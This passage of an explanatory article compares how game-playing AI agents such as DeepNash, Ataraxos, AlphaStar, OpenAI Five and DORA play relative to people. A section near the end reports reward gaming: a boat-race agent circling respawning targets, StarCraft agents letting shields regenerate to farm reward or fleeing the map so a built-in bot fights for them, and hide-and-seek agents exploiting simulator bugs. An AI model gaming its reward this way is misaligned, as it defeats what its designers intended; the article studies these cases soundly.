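These moves have the same purpose as a poker bluff. If only the 10 ever chased an 8, the opponent would know the chasing piece was the 10 and could safely attack it with the Spy. Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "deception" because a human observer would naturally describe the moves that way. Training rewarded DeepNash only for winning, so the examples show what the moves accomplished but not that the network represents an opponent's false belief.

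DeepNash also gave up pieces to keep information hidden. In one position, it had lost a 7 and an 8, but its opponent's 10, 9, one 8 and two 7s had been revealed. DeepNash's remaining pieces were all still hidden, and only two had moved. The network forecast a result of 0.403 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to about a 70% chance of winning, and DeepNash did win. In another position, it could have captured a 6 with its 9 but gave the move zero probability. Perolat and colleagues think this was because the capture would have revealed the 9. Strong human players also sacrifice material to keep information hidden, but they have no agreed measure of how many pieces that information is worth. Self-play gave DeepNash a forecast for each position, which in effect put a value on the hidden information.

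Many of its starting arrangements would also look sensible to a strong player. It nearly always placed the flag on the back row, usually behind bombs, which cannot move and destroy most attackers. It often kept its Spy near its 9 or 8 to protect that piece from the enemy 10. Occasionally it left the flag without bombs. De Boer approved, because the flag is easier to find late in the game if an opponent can rely on bombs being around it. The network could produce billions of arrangements, far more than a person could prepare.

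### Ataraxos against the best human player

Ataraxos is much stronger. Sokota and colleagues trained it on 163 million games against itself, making large changes to its policy early on and smaller ones later. They also pulled its policy towards random play, and weakened this pull as the changes got smaller, which kept the changes from setting off the usual cycles. When they weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play became too predictable and often easy to exploit. Training cost less than $8,000, while they estimate that DeepNash's would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

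Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches before each move. A separate network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out 1,000 continuations from positions that fit those predictions. It then shifts its move probabilities towards the moves that did best and picks one at random according to the new probabilities. The search takes just over a second per move.

The guessing network learned only from games that Ataraxos played against itself. Against a person, the program still models its opponent as a copy of itself rather than as a human, both when it estimates which pieces the opponent has and when it plays out possible continuations. The search also has to stay close to the trained policy. When the researchers removed that restriction, the program's rating fell from 2218 to 1733, below the 2095 it achieved without search, because the search relied on quirks of the program's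 own network that other opponents do not share.

Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships, played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. The researchers told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, so he could repeatedly exploit any weakness he found. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. De Boer considered the inability to adapt a large handicap, and top players rarely beat one another by such margins, because good play in Stratego involves unavoidable risks. Ataraxos later won 38 of 40 demonstration games against other players at the 2025 world championship.

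A version for Barrage Stratego, which uses eight pieces per player and calls for more risk and bluffing, played four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players and won them all. It used no search in three of the series, the closest of which was against Niemeijer, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. It later played him again with search and had 31 wins, 14 losses and 5 draws.

None of these matches measures exploitability. Niemeijer had a fair chance in twenty games to find a weakness that a person could use, but a program like the one trained to beat DORA could search for weaknesses over millions of games.

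### What players said about Ataraxos

Players found Ataraxos's starting arrangements more aggressive and less structured than their own. It put valuable pieces near the front more often, placed more bombs in the front two rows, and more often hid its flag in a back corner, which people consider difficult to defend. Both Ataraxos and DeepNash learned the game from scratch, but DeepNash, like most strong players, seldom put bombs on the front row. Ataraxos is stronger, so its bomb placement might be better, but the programs differ in too many other ways to tell from this comparison.

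During the game, Ataraxos moved its pieces in ways that made them hard to identify. It used some bluffs less often than people do and tried others that people consider too risky. It was more willing than people to accept a draw in the opening when continuing would have put it at a disadvantage. When losing, it persistently stalled and harassed its opponent, which some players consider rude. Some of its gambles also struck them as arrogant and disrespectful.

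Stalling and gambling seem rude or arrogant because people expect an opponent to follow social customs that are not in the rules. Self-play gives a program no reason to learn those customs, and breaking them doesn't hurt its chances in a game with one opponent. The players also felt that Ataraxos was uncannily lucky, with the right piece always in the right place. A well-balanced opponent would leave this impression, and would also raise a suspicion like Kim's, because any reply to it will often be wrong. Sokota and colleagues report these remarks without counting how often people and the program did each thing, so the remarks are better evidence of what surprised players than of how large the differences were.

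### Bluffing like a person, but not as often or as evenly

In games with hidden information, programs and people separately learn to bluff, protect secrets and vary their choices, because their opponents can respond to patterns. This similarity comes from the rules of the games, so it does not show that the programs reason about other minds as a poker player does. Libratus ignored its opponents' habits, and Ataraxos treated Niemeijer as a copy of itself.

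Self-trained agents look less like people when their play is described more precisely. Ataraxos and good human Stratego players both bluff, but they differ in which bluffs they try. Pluribus and poker professionals both balance their bets, but they differ in when they lead. A measure based on probabilities, such as KL divergence, would capture these differences, while a list of shared tactics would not. Calculating it would require reliable data on how often people choose each action in the same situations, but the comparisons for both games rest mainly on the impressions of players and developers.

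People struggle mostly with execution. A player can learn the formula for bluffs in a minute, and could randomise by glancing at the second hand of a watch. But real hold'em has far more kinds of hand and bet sizes than the one-bet game, and no short formula gives the right probabilities for all of them. Michael Redmond had a different difficulty with AlphaGo in Go, because he could not say what some moves were for. Poker professionals could explain a bet of 20 times the pot after facing a few, and they could add such bets to their own play without matching the rates at which Libratus made them.

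## StarCraft: how much depends on human examples

Libratus, DeepNash and Ataraxos learned to bluff without human games, but AlphaStar's developers did not expect self-play alone to work in StarCraft II. DeepMind wrote in *AlphaStar*, its October 2019 announcement of the final version, that a system has "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies in the game without some prior knowledge. If this is true of real-time strategy games in general, agents will play them like people at least partly because they had to start by copying human play.

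### Why random exploration rarely works

In poker, a small change in play, such as betting with losing cards, can pay off within a single hand. StarCraft is harder, and Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. To switch to flying units, it must construct the right buildings, produce the units and control them well in battle. That takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps, with about 10^26 possible actions at each.

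An agent that gets only the first steps of a new strategy right spends resources on units it cannot use, so it loses more often than before. Training then makes those steps less likely, even if the complete strategy would have beaten the old one.

Suppose that a flying strategy depends on 50 separate decisions. An agent that gets each one right half the time will complete the strategy about once in 10^15 games, while one that gets each right 95% of the time will complete it in about 8% of games:

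$$0.5^{50} \approx 10^{-15}, \qquad 0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

The numbers are invented, but they show why imitation helps so much. An imitator can play the strategy badly, as long as it completes it often enough for self-play to test whether it wins. AlphaZero could also test unlikely moves by searching ahead before playing them. AlphaStar does not search, so it has to play out a new strategy to learn whether it works.

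### Four uses of human games

AlphaStar's training began with imitation. For each of the three races, a network learned to predict players' actions from 971,000 recorded games by people in the top 22% of the rankings. Further training on 16,000 wins by much stronger players raised its win rate against the game's built-in Elite bot from 87% to 96%. Before any self-play, the networks ranked above 84% of human players on average.

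The network also received a summary of the strategy in each recorded game. The summary listed the first 20 units and buildings the player produced, in order, and the types of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared later. The same network could follow many human strategies when given different summaries. The researchers left the summary out 10% of the time, and the final agent played without one against people.

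Self-play then started from the imitator's parameters instead of random ones. Throughout, a penalty based on KL divergence kept the agent's action probabilities near the imitator's. This made the agent less likely to abandon a strategy that people use just because it was currently playing that strategy badly.

Finally, in some training games, the agent received a summary of a randomly chosen human game and earned extra reward for following it. One reward depended on the edit distance between the human's build order and the agent's, meaning the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. If the person built A, B, C and D and the agent skipped B, the distance is 1. Another reward compared which types of units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. Each reward was active a quarter of the time. These rewards directly address the problem of the flying units, because the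 agent is rewarded for completing a strategy before it has learned to win with it.

### What the ablation found

Vinyals and colleagues measured the value of the human games with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see how much each contributes. They rated each version by its results against a fixed set of test agents, on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0.

| Agent | Rating |
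|---|---|
| Self-play with no human games | 149 |
| Built-in bot, very easy level | 418 |
| Built-in bot, Elite level | 603 |
| Imitation only, no self-play | 936 |
| Self-play starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategy summaries as well | 1,540 |

The agent trained from scratch was closer in strength to the bot that never acts than to the very easy bot. Even the Elite bot plays only about as well as a human in the Gold league, the third-lowest of StarCraft's seven leagues.

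Human games did much more than give the agent a starting point. Self-play from the imitator's settings added only 84 points to imitation alone, while the penalty for departing from the imitator's play added another 380. According to DeepMind, some strategies are easier to improve than others, so an agent trained without the penalty concentrates on those. It then gets worse at the strategies it neglects, which makes them look even less promising, and it eventually abandons them.

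The experiment covered one map and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss, and each version trained for only 10 billion steps. That takes a little over two days at the 50,000 steps per second that Vinyals and colleagues report for full training, whereas the final agents trained for 44 days. The agent trained from scratch might have improved a great deal with more time. It also learned only from wins and losses, without rewards for intermediate achievements or an easier version of the game to start on. The ablation therefore shows that human games were essential to this method in a short training run, but not that StarCraft is impossible to learn without them.

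The agent is also too weak to show whether strong self-play would lead to human strategies in StarCraft, as it partly did in chess.

### Counter-strategies and the league

StarCraft has many strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that trains only against its latest self can cycle through strategies and forget how to beat its earlier ones. In the ablations, pure self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and games against past versions. But its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

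Choosing at random among the past agents saved in AlphaStar's league would waste many games on opponents that the agent already beats every time. The league instead chose a past opponent B with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{(1-w_B)^p}{\sum_C (1-w_C)^p}$$

where w_B is the agent's win rate against B, and a larger p puts more weight on the hardest opponents. Suppose p is 2 and the agent beats three past opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. It will then play them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games.

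The three main agents, one for each race, played half of their games against opponents chosen this way and at least 35% against current agents. The rest were mostly against past exploiters and old versions that they could no longer beat. Exploiters train to find weaknesses in other agents and do not need to play well against everyone. Some trained only against the current main agents, and others looked for strategies that would beat the whole league. In the ablations, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

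The exploiters also depended on human games. Each time the league saved a copy of an exploiter that targeted the main agents, it reset that exploiter to the imitator's parameters. It reset the other exploiters a quarter of the times it saved them. The search for weaknesses therefore kept restarting from human play, which probably made the league better at finding weaknesses that a person might exploit.

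By the end, the league contained almost 900 saved players. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time and at least one was an exploiter. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents. The main agents had mostly improved without cycling between strategies, even though many such cycles are possible in the game.

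The final agents won 61 of 90 ranked games on Battle.net, the official game server. They played under anonymous accounts, so nobody could study them and repeatedly attack the same weakness, as Kellin Pelrine did with KataGo.

### What professionals found familiar and strange

An earlier version played the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz in December 2018 and beat each of them 5–0. It played only Protoss, on one map, and TLO was not playing his usual race. DeepMind's January announcement of the matches, *AlphaStar* (2019), quotes both players. MaNa was impressed by "a very human style of gameplay I wouldn't have expected". TLO said the agent turned well-known strategies on their heads and used others he had not thought of.

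Early in training, the agents favoured risky attacks in the first minutes of the game. They later dropped these for other strategies, such as crowding a base with extra workers to strengthen their economy, or sacrificing two flying units to disrupt the opponent's workers. DeepMind compares this to how human players have replaced popular strategies over the years. But AlphaStar had already learned from players who had been through much of that history, so imitation could explain the resemblance.

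The pace of its play was also fairly human. It averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa, and DeepMind attributes this lower rate partly to imitation. It shifted its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, much as the professionals did, although this version could see them without moving a camera. Its short bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

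For the final version, the developers agreed with professional players on a camera view and tighter limits on action speed. TLO said the agent's control was excellent but not beyond what a person could theoretically achieve. He also said it felt more human because it sometimes missed something when he attacked in several places at once. The agent could still select distant groups of units more flexibly than people can, but it seldom seemed to do so, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to its training on human examples.

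Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, another professional, thought AlphaStar had the speed of the best players but a style "entirely its own". He called its play "unimaginably unusual" and attributed this to the league. MaNa also said AlphaStar had developed strategies different from human players' strategies, though he could still spot weaknesses.

The players mostly recognised how AlphaStar controlled its units and were more surprised by its strategies. This is plausible because AlphaStar was penalised for unusual individual actions, but small departures from human play can still add up over thousands of steps. But the evidence is thin, because TLO co-wrote the research paper, the other two players had advised the team, and DeepMind chose which remarks to publish. Also, nobody counted how often AlphaStar's choices matched those of people in the same situations.

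### OpenAI Five: no human games, but human advice

Dota 2 shares several of StarCraft's difficulties. Two teams of five players each defend a base, see only the areas near their own units and buildings, and play for about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned to play without examples from human games. After ten months of training, it beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although people abandoned over 40% of the games it won. All its matches were limited to 17 of the game's 117 characters.

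Human knowledge entered the agent's training in other ways. The developers rewarded it for winning, gaining gold and experience, and destroying enemy buildings, and penalised it when its heroes died. They chose these rewards once, at the start, from their own knowledge of what players consider good. They also wrote fixed rules for which items to buy and which abilities to improve. They took one small detail from human games, how often people buy each item, and used it to vary the agent's purchases during training.

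The developers also had to help it explore. Roshan, a powerful monster, easily killed the untrained agents, so they could have learned never to go near it before they were strong enough to win, the same problem as with StarCraft's flying units. To prevent this, the developers gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, so that even weak agents sometimes killed it. At another stage, all five heroes tended to stay together in one part of the map, so the developers penalised them for leaving their assigned areas. A later test suggested that this penalty was unnecessary.

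In a small experiment without the intermediate rewards, the agent still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, but it needed far more games. It played the early game less well but had learned to coordinate its fights later on. The experiment was too small to show whether an agent could reach championship level without the rewards.

Berner and colleagues also summarise what human players said about the agent's style. Early in training, it fought large group battles instead of gathering resources, and couldn't recover if it fell behind. Later, it gave more resources to its strongest heroes, as people commonly do, and avoided fights when it was losing. The final agent broadly resembled human players, but it moved heroes around the map more often, attacked more readily with badly wounded heroes, and was quicker to use abilities that take a long time to recharge, which people tend to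 save for a better opportunity.

So an agent can develop a partly human style in a complex real-time game without copying human players. But it is unclear how much of that style came from the game itself, because the agent earned rewards for things human players value. Berner and colleagues think the rewards probably influenced its style.

### Generals.io: learning from wins and losses

Generals.io is a simpler real-time strategy game. Two players expand across a grid, build up armies and try to capture each other's base, called a general. They can see only their own cells and the cells next to them, but a scoreboard shows how much land and how many troops each player has.

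Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, present a Generals.io agent that first imitated strong players. According to Straka's account of the whole project, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, the imitator ranked around 150th on the public ladder, and self-play moved it up to around 100th. But every run ended in the same extremely aggressive style, which people could beat by defending well and building a lasting advantage. The researchers then added rewards for land, troops and castles, which produce more troops. The agent expanded better and sometimes spent the many troops needed to capture a castle, which the aggressive version never did. Versions with different reward weights developed visibly different styles.

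Starting from human games therefore does not guarantee that an agent will end up with a human style, or that self-play will improve it much. In the StarCraft ablation, self-play raised the imitator's rating only slightly until the researchers added the penalty for departing from human play.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, removed both the human games and the extra rewards. Their new agent started with random settings and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It played only against its current self, with no league or past opponents. This was possible mainly because the new simulator was much faster. It could run more than 40 million game steps per second on a single graphics processor, while the earlier one ran about 3,500.

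The agent still needed help at the start. On a full-size map, the generals are at least 17 steps apart, and an agent that moves at random almost never captures one. Straka and colleagues first placed the generals only 2–6 steps apart, then moved them farther apart in four stages. The agent advanced to the next stage once it won at least 60% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. This solves the exploration problem by making early success easy, without showing the agent how a person would play.

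After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly rankings during its two-month test. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. In a smaller experiment, extra rewards still sped up early learning, giving a lead of 150 rating points after 24 hours but only 90 after 48.

DeepMind's claim therefore does not apply to every real-time strategy game with hidden information, but it may still be right about StarCraft. Generals.io has only one kind of troop and no chain of buildings to complete before a new kind becomes useful. At each step, its agent chooses among fewer than 5,000 actions, compared with about 10^26 in StarCraft. The workarounds used in Dota 2 and Generals.io were also specific to those games, and nobody has shown that similar ones would be enough for StarCraft.

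Straka and colleagues found one part of the network that appears to locate the hidden general, as people also try to do in this game. They divided the board into 64 blocks and checked which block this part gave the most weight. After the agent had met enemy troops but before it had seen the general, the block was the right one or next to it on 79% of turns, compared with 12% for a random guess. They did not test whether the agent uses this information to choose its moves, and most other parts of the network had no clear meaning.

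There is much less evidence about whether its strategies look human. The creator of a rival program called its ability to move troops in complex situations "phenomenal", but that describes its skill, not whether a person would play the same way. The agent's games are public, so researchers could compare its choices with those of strong players. Of the strong agents that learned these real-time games without imitating people, only OpenAI Five has been described in terms of how human its play seemed, and its rewards were based on human ideas of good play.

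## How human-made rules shape what agents find

Nearly all the games discussed so far were made by people for other people to play. People tend to keep games that let them improve and choose between styles, and to change or abandon the others. This selection might lead any strong learner to play like a human, even one that has never seen a human game. The main research behind this idea is about how many strong styles a game has, not whether people would recognise them.

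### The spinning top

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues start from two things that keep players interested. Practice makes players better, so the stronger player usually wins. But players of similar skill can have different styles, each good against some rivals and bad against others. The researchers picture every possible strategy arranged on a vertical axis by strength. The width at each height shows how many styles at that level beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

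Czarnecki and colleagues propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the variety of styles. The shape is widest at middling skill. It narrows at high skill because fewer styles hold up against very strong opponents, and at low skill because few strategies lose to all the others.

To measure the width, they take a table P of results between many strategies and calculate its equilibrium. The strategies that the equilibrium uses form the first cluster. They then remove these and repeat the calculation on the rest:

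$$N_{i+1} = \operatorname{supp}\Big(\operatorname{Nash}\big(P \mid \Pi \setminus (N_1 \cup \dots \cup N_i)\big)\Big)$$

Π is the full set of strategies, and "supp" denotes those with a probability above zero in the equilibrium. Suppose there are five strategies. One beats all the others, one loses to all the others, and the remaining three beat one another in a cycle. The clusters then contain one, three and one strategies, so the structure is widest in the middle, like a spinning top.

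Even noughts and crosses has more than 10^567 strategies, so the team had to sample them. For most games, they built about 1,000 agents from two standard search methods, varied how far the agents searched, and included some that tried to lose. For StarCraft, they used agents from AlphaStar's training. All nine human games they chose, including Connect Four and Go on a 3-by-3 board, had roughly the predicted shape, but some games that theorists had invented did not. In Blotto, the clusters kept growing with skill, because an unexploitable player has to mix evenly over every rearrangement of the same forces.

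Sampled programs might not play like people, so *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) looked for the same shape in over a billion recorded human games. It found the most cycles at ratings between about 1300 and 1700, where most players are, and fewer at higher and lower ratings. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern among online players of Xiangqi (Chinese chess). None of these studies measured enjoyment, and nine popular games are too few to show that people prefer games with this shape.

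If few styles of play remain at the highest level of skill, that would make strong programs play like people only if skilled people were already close to that level. Programs now beat everyone at chess and Go, so the best people may still be at a level with room for several styles. The clusters are also based on game results, not moves. Different training runs of AlphaZero preferred different replies in the Ruy Lopez, but the replies are about equally good, so clustering might not tell them apart.

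The method can also put very different players in the same cluster. A program trained to attack KataGo beats it, KataGo beats an amateur, and the amateur beats the attacking program. If these were the only three players in the table, they would form one cluster, although KataGo is far stronger than the other two against ordinary opponents.

The rules of Go also allow a vast amount of play that no person would consider. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the game contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), a longer version of the paper, explains how to construct it. Each player first places stones on their own half of the board to spell out a code number. Both then look up the two numbers in a table that lists who should win, and play to produce that result. Because the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, it can contain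 an enormous cycle. These strategies are weak, so training to win should lead a program away from them.

### Chess with different rules

Changing the rules of chess shows how much of AlphaZero's familiar play depends on those rules. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained the program from scratch on nine variants, each with one main change. Each version then played 10,000 fast games against itself. The team estimated how many pawns each piece was worth by finding the values that best predicted the results from each side's piece counts.

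| Rules | Games with the new kind of move | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | – | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | – | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Players can capture their own pieces | 52.5% | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| Pawns can step backwards | 96.3% | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns can move two squares from anywhere | 94% | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
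| Pawns can step sideways | 99.6% | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The piece values for ordinary chess are again close to those in textbooks. When pawns gained new moves, the other pieces became less valuable relative to them. When pawns could move sideways, a knight or bishop was worth only about two pawns, and AlphaZero often traded one for two pawns.

AlphaZero's openings also changed with the rules. The version trained on ordinary chess strongly preferred the Berlin Defence, in which White's main reply is to castle. Without castling, that line is impossible, and AlphaZero had no equally strong preference for another. When pawns could step backwards, it strongly favoured the French Defence, which it had gradually dropped in ordinary chess. When pawns could advance only one square at a time, it gave 60% of its probability to four quiet first moves that together get 13% in ordinary chess.

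Vladimir Kramnik, who worked on this study, described most of the new play in familiar terms, such as exposed kings and pawns that are hard to stop. But he called some patterns "alien" in the variant where pawns can move sideways. Chess players plan around permanent weaknesses in the pawn structure, but in this variant pawns can always step sideways to repair them. White won every game in a small sample of slower games that opened with the Chigorin Defence in this variant. The team could see no quick tactical reason for this, only an advantage that built up slowly.

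This fits the idea that AlphaZero's chess looks familiar partly because people developed their theory under the same rules. It doesn't show that human-made rules generally lead to humanlike play. Hardly anyone had played these variants seriously, so there were no human games to compare with AlphaZero's. Kramnik might also find sideways pawns less alien after years of practice. The researchers also chose rule changes they hoped would preserve the symmetry and appeal of chess. A stronger test would include rules that nobody chose for their appeal.

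### Limits on speed and sight

StarCraft's designers assumed that players would act at human speed and look at one part of the map at a time. The game has no rule against taking tens of thousands of actions per minute, because no person could. Some earlier programs acted that fast, and others watched the whole map at once. Vinyals and colleagues point out that some strategies that work between people fail against programs with such abilities.

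DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 different actions in any five seconds and gave it a camera view much like a human player's. It also had a delay of about 110 milliseconds between seeing something and acting. After each action, it had to decide in advance when it would next look at the game, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could react late to a surprise.

The researchers tested the action limit in short training runs on one map. AlphaStar's rating was 1,540 with the chosen limit, 1,536 with half as many actions and 1,392 with no limit. They suggest that an agent with unlimited actions spends its training perfecting its control of units and learns fewer strategies. If so, a limit could make play more human by pushing the agent to win through planning, as people have to. With longer training, the agent with no limit might still do better, because it could eventually learn both.

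These tests measured AlphaStar's strength, which the camera reduced, but not how human its play was. The direct evidence for that is mostly TLO's remark that the version with a camera felt more human. AlphaStar had also trained on human games, so it is hard to say how much of its style came from the limits.

### Clues that only people use

Designers also use a game's appearance to guide players. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) asked 40 people to play a small game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Nobody told them the goal, but they finished in just under a minute on average. Another 40 people played the same game with new graphics that hid what the objects were, and took about two minutes. A program that started with no knowledge of the world needed about four million actions for either version.

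In a larger game, people's average time rose from 1.8 to 20 minutes when the researchers hid all the visual clues about objects. Many players gave up, and some said they could finish only by memorising the game. The researchers did not test a program on this game because it was too large for the methods of the time.

The rules, the rewards and the shortest route stayed the same throughout. A person who sees a picture of a ladder knows where to go, but a program that starts from scratch has to discover what the ladder does. Recognisable pictures therefore do little to make such a program play like a person, although they may strongly affect how people play.

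### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, ramps and movable boxes. The hiders scored +1 at each moment when all of them were hidden and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Neither team earned points just for using the objects.

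At first, the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to jump into the shelters, and the hiders soon responded by locking the ramps far away. Children with the same equipment might well try all of these tactics.

The researchers expected progress to end there. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and if an agent held on to the box beneath it, the box moved too. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

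Dharna and colleagues describe two other surprises. In an early version, the floor had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for going too far. The hiders also found that pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle sent it through the wall, so the seekers could no longer use the ramp.

Agents learned to build shelters and ride boxes from the same reward and training method. The shelters look humanlike because simulated walls block sight much as real ones do, while riding a box looks alien because an agent can push itself differently in the simulator than in the real world. Baker and colleagues call the skills "human-relevant", but they compared the agents with others rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations, not with people playing the same game. Those other agents moved boxes much less when their reward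 counted every detail of the world rather than only the boxes' positions.

### When the score or the boundary is wrong

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. In another case that Dharna and colleagues collected, researchers trained an agent to maximise its score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. A person can see that the point of a race is to finish, but the agent was rewarded only for its score.

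Something similar happened in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. The designers rewarded the agents for damaging an enemy's health or shields. Protoss shields recover over time, so the agents stopped finishing off Protoss units. They let the shields recover and then damaged them again for more reward.

In other early experiments with the same battles, the researchers removed the intermediate rewards. The agents' results improved, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the games, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in program then took over and fought well for them. The researchers had to change how the boundary worked.

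Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards, as in the boat race and the shield example, from environments that lack a constraint, as in the missing boundary example. They acknowledge that the two overlap. Fixing the endless floor in hide-and-seek, for example, took both a new penalty and a new boundary. They chose their 26 cases for being surprising, so the collection cannot show how often training goes wrong in these ways.

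### Rules people chose and gaps they missed

Libratus's bets of 20 times the pot surprised people as much as the box riding did. Both strategies were possible in their games, and both worked. But people designed no-limit poker to let players choose the size of their bets, and professionals responded to the huge bets by making more of them themselves. Nobody intended hide-and-seek agents to be able to push themselves through the air. An alien strategy can therefore come from a rule that people chose to make a game worth playing, or from a gap that they never thought to close.

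Attacks on KataGo have exploited two kinds of rules. One attack used scoring rules that programmers had set for computer play, and a ban on early passes stopped it without taking anything important away from Go. Another, the encircling attack, uses the ordinary rules of capture. Banning it would change the game that people play, so KataGo has to learn to defend against it.

Rules that people designed can steer a program towards human strategies because people have spent a long time working out what succeeds under them. People have also revised the rules over that time. For example, in Shatranj, an ancestor of chess, the queen and bishop were much weaker and stalemate counted as a win. An unintended gap in the rules has no such history, so a program that exploits one usually has no human strategy to rediscover.

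Old and popular games should therefore contain fewer gaps than a new simulator that only its developers have tested. But people can find only the gaps they can use. StarCraft II had been played professionally for years, and its developers still had to help DeepMind work out a limit on actions, because no human player had been fast enough to need one.

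## Diplomacy and Hanabi: conventions people do not share

The guarantee that holds for unfamiliar play in two-player zero-sum games disappears when players need one another's help. An agent then has to make the same choices as its partners, even where the rules give no reason to prefer one choice to another. A convention, such as driving on the left, is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if the others use it too. In Diplomacy and the cooperative card game Hanabi, an agent that learns by playing with itself can learn conventions that people do not share.

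### Two allies, east or west

Suppose two allies in Diplomacy can each attack east or west. They score 1 if they attack in the same direction and 0 otherwise. Both attacking east is an equilibrium, and so is both attacking west, because in either case neither ally gains by switching alone.

Self-play settles on one of the two conventions by chance. If the agent's copy attacks east with probability p, attacking east scores p on average and attacking west scores 1 − p. An untrained agent starts with p near 0.5. Once a few lucky games push p to 0.51, east scores slightly better, so training makes it more common, and its advantage grows until the agent always attacks east. Another training run may produce an agent that always attacks west. Each agent then scores 1 with a copy of itself, but the two score 0 together. This differs from two-player zero-sum games, where players can use strategies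 from different equilibria without changing the expected score.

A real game contains many choices like this. With five independent ones, two separately trained agents match on all of them with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 3\%$$

Separate runs are more likely to agree if something biases them toward the same choices. If each run has an 80% chance of settling on east, two runs agree on one choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. They agree on all five choices about 15% of the time.

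Self-play can also get stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for everyone. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a team in which nobody tries to pass on information. Players then have no reason to pay attention to what others do, and since nobody pays attention, nobody has a reason to start communicating.

Having more than two players is not enough to cause these problems. Pluribus did well against professionals in six-player poker, where players do not need to cooperate. In Diplomacy, an order to support an ally's attack has to match that attack exactly or it has no effect.

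### How DORA trains

The main obstacle for DORA, which learned without human games, was the number of possible moves. A player may command up to 17 units with about 26 valid orders each, so there are often more than 10^20 combinations of orders in one turn.

DORA uses one network to propose sets of orders and another to forecast each player's final score. On every turn of a training game, it samples 250 sets of orders for each player and keeps the 50 most likely. It then analyses that turn alone with a regret method like those used in poker, using the forecasts to value the positions that could follow. The result is an approximate equilibrium that assigns probabilities to each player's sets of orders, and DORA usually picks its own orders at random according to those probabilities. Training moves the first network's output towards the equilibrium probabilities and the second's towards the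 equilibrium's forecast value.

This loop cannot learn a good set of orders that the first network never proposes. In one game against a person, an earlier version left an army where only two of more than four million possible sets of enemy orders could destroy it. The program evaluated neither, but human players quickly saw them. DORA also takes sets of orders that already look good, randomly changes the orders of a few neighbouring units, and adds the best of about 1,000 such variations to the candidates if it improves the player's predicted result. In the two-player game, this made the agent clearly stronger, while trying completely random orders helped much less.

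### DORA with two players and with seven

In the two-player version, France against Austria, each player has one opponent and no allies. DORA scored an average of 78% there against five people, including the top-ranked player on the site where they competed. They could practise against it as often as they liked before the official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side, before the correction for luck.

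Bakhtin and colleagues put one agent among six copies of another in the seven-player game. A win scores 100%, and in a draw the surviving players split the score in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each holds. SearchBot, one of the strongest earlier agents, combines a network trained on human games with a search on each turn.

| Game | Agent measured | Other players | Average score | Score if equally strong |
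|---|---|---|---|---|
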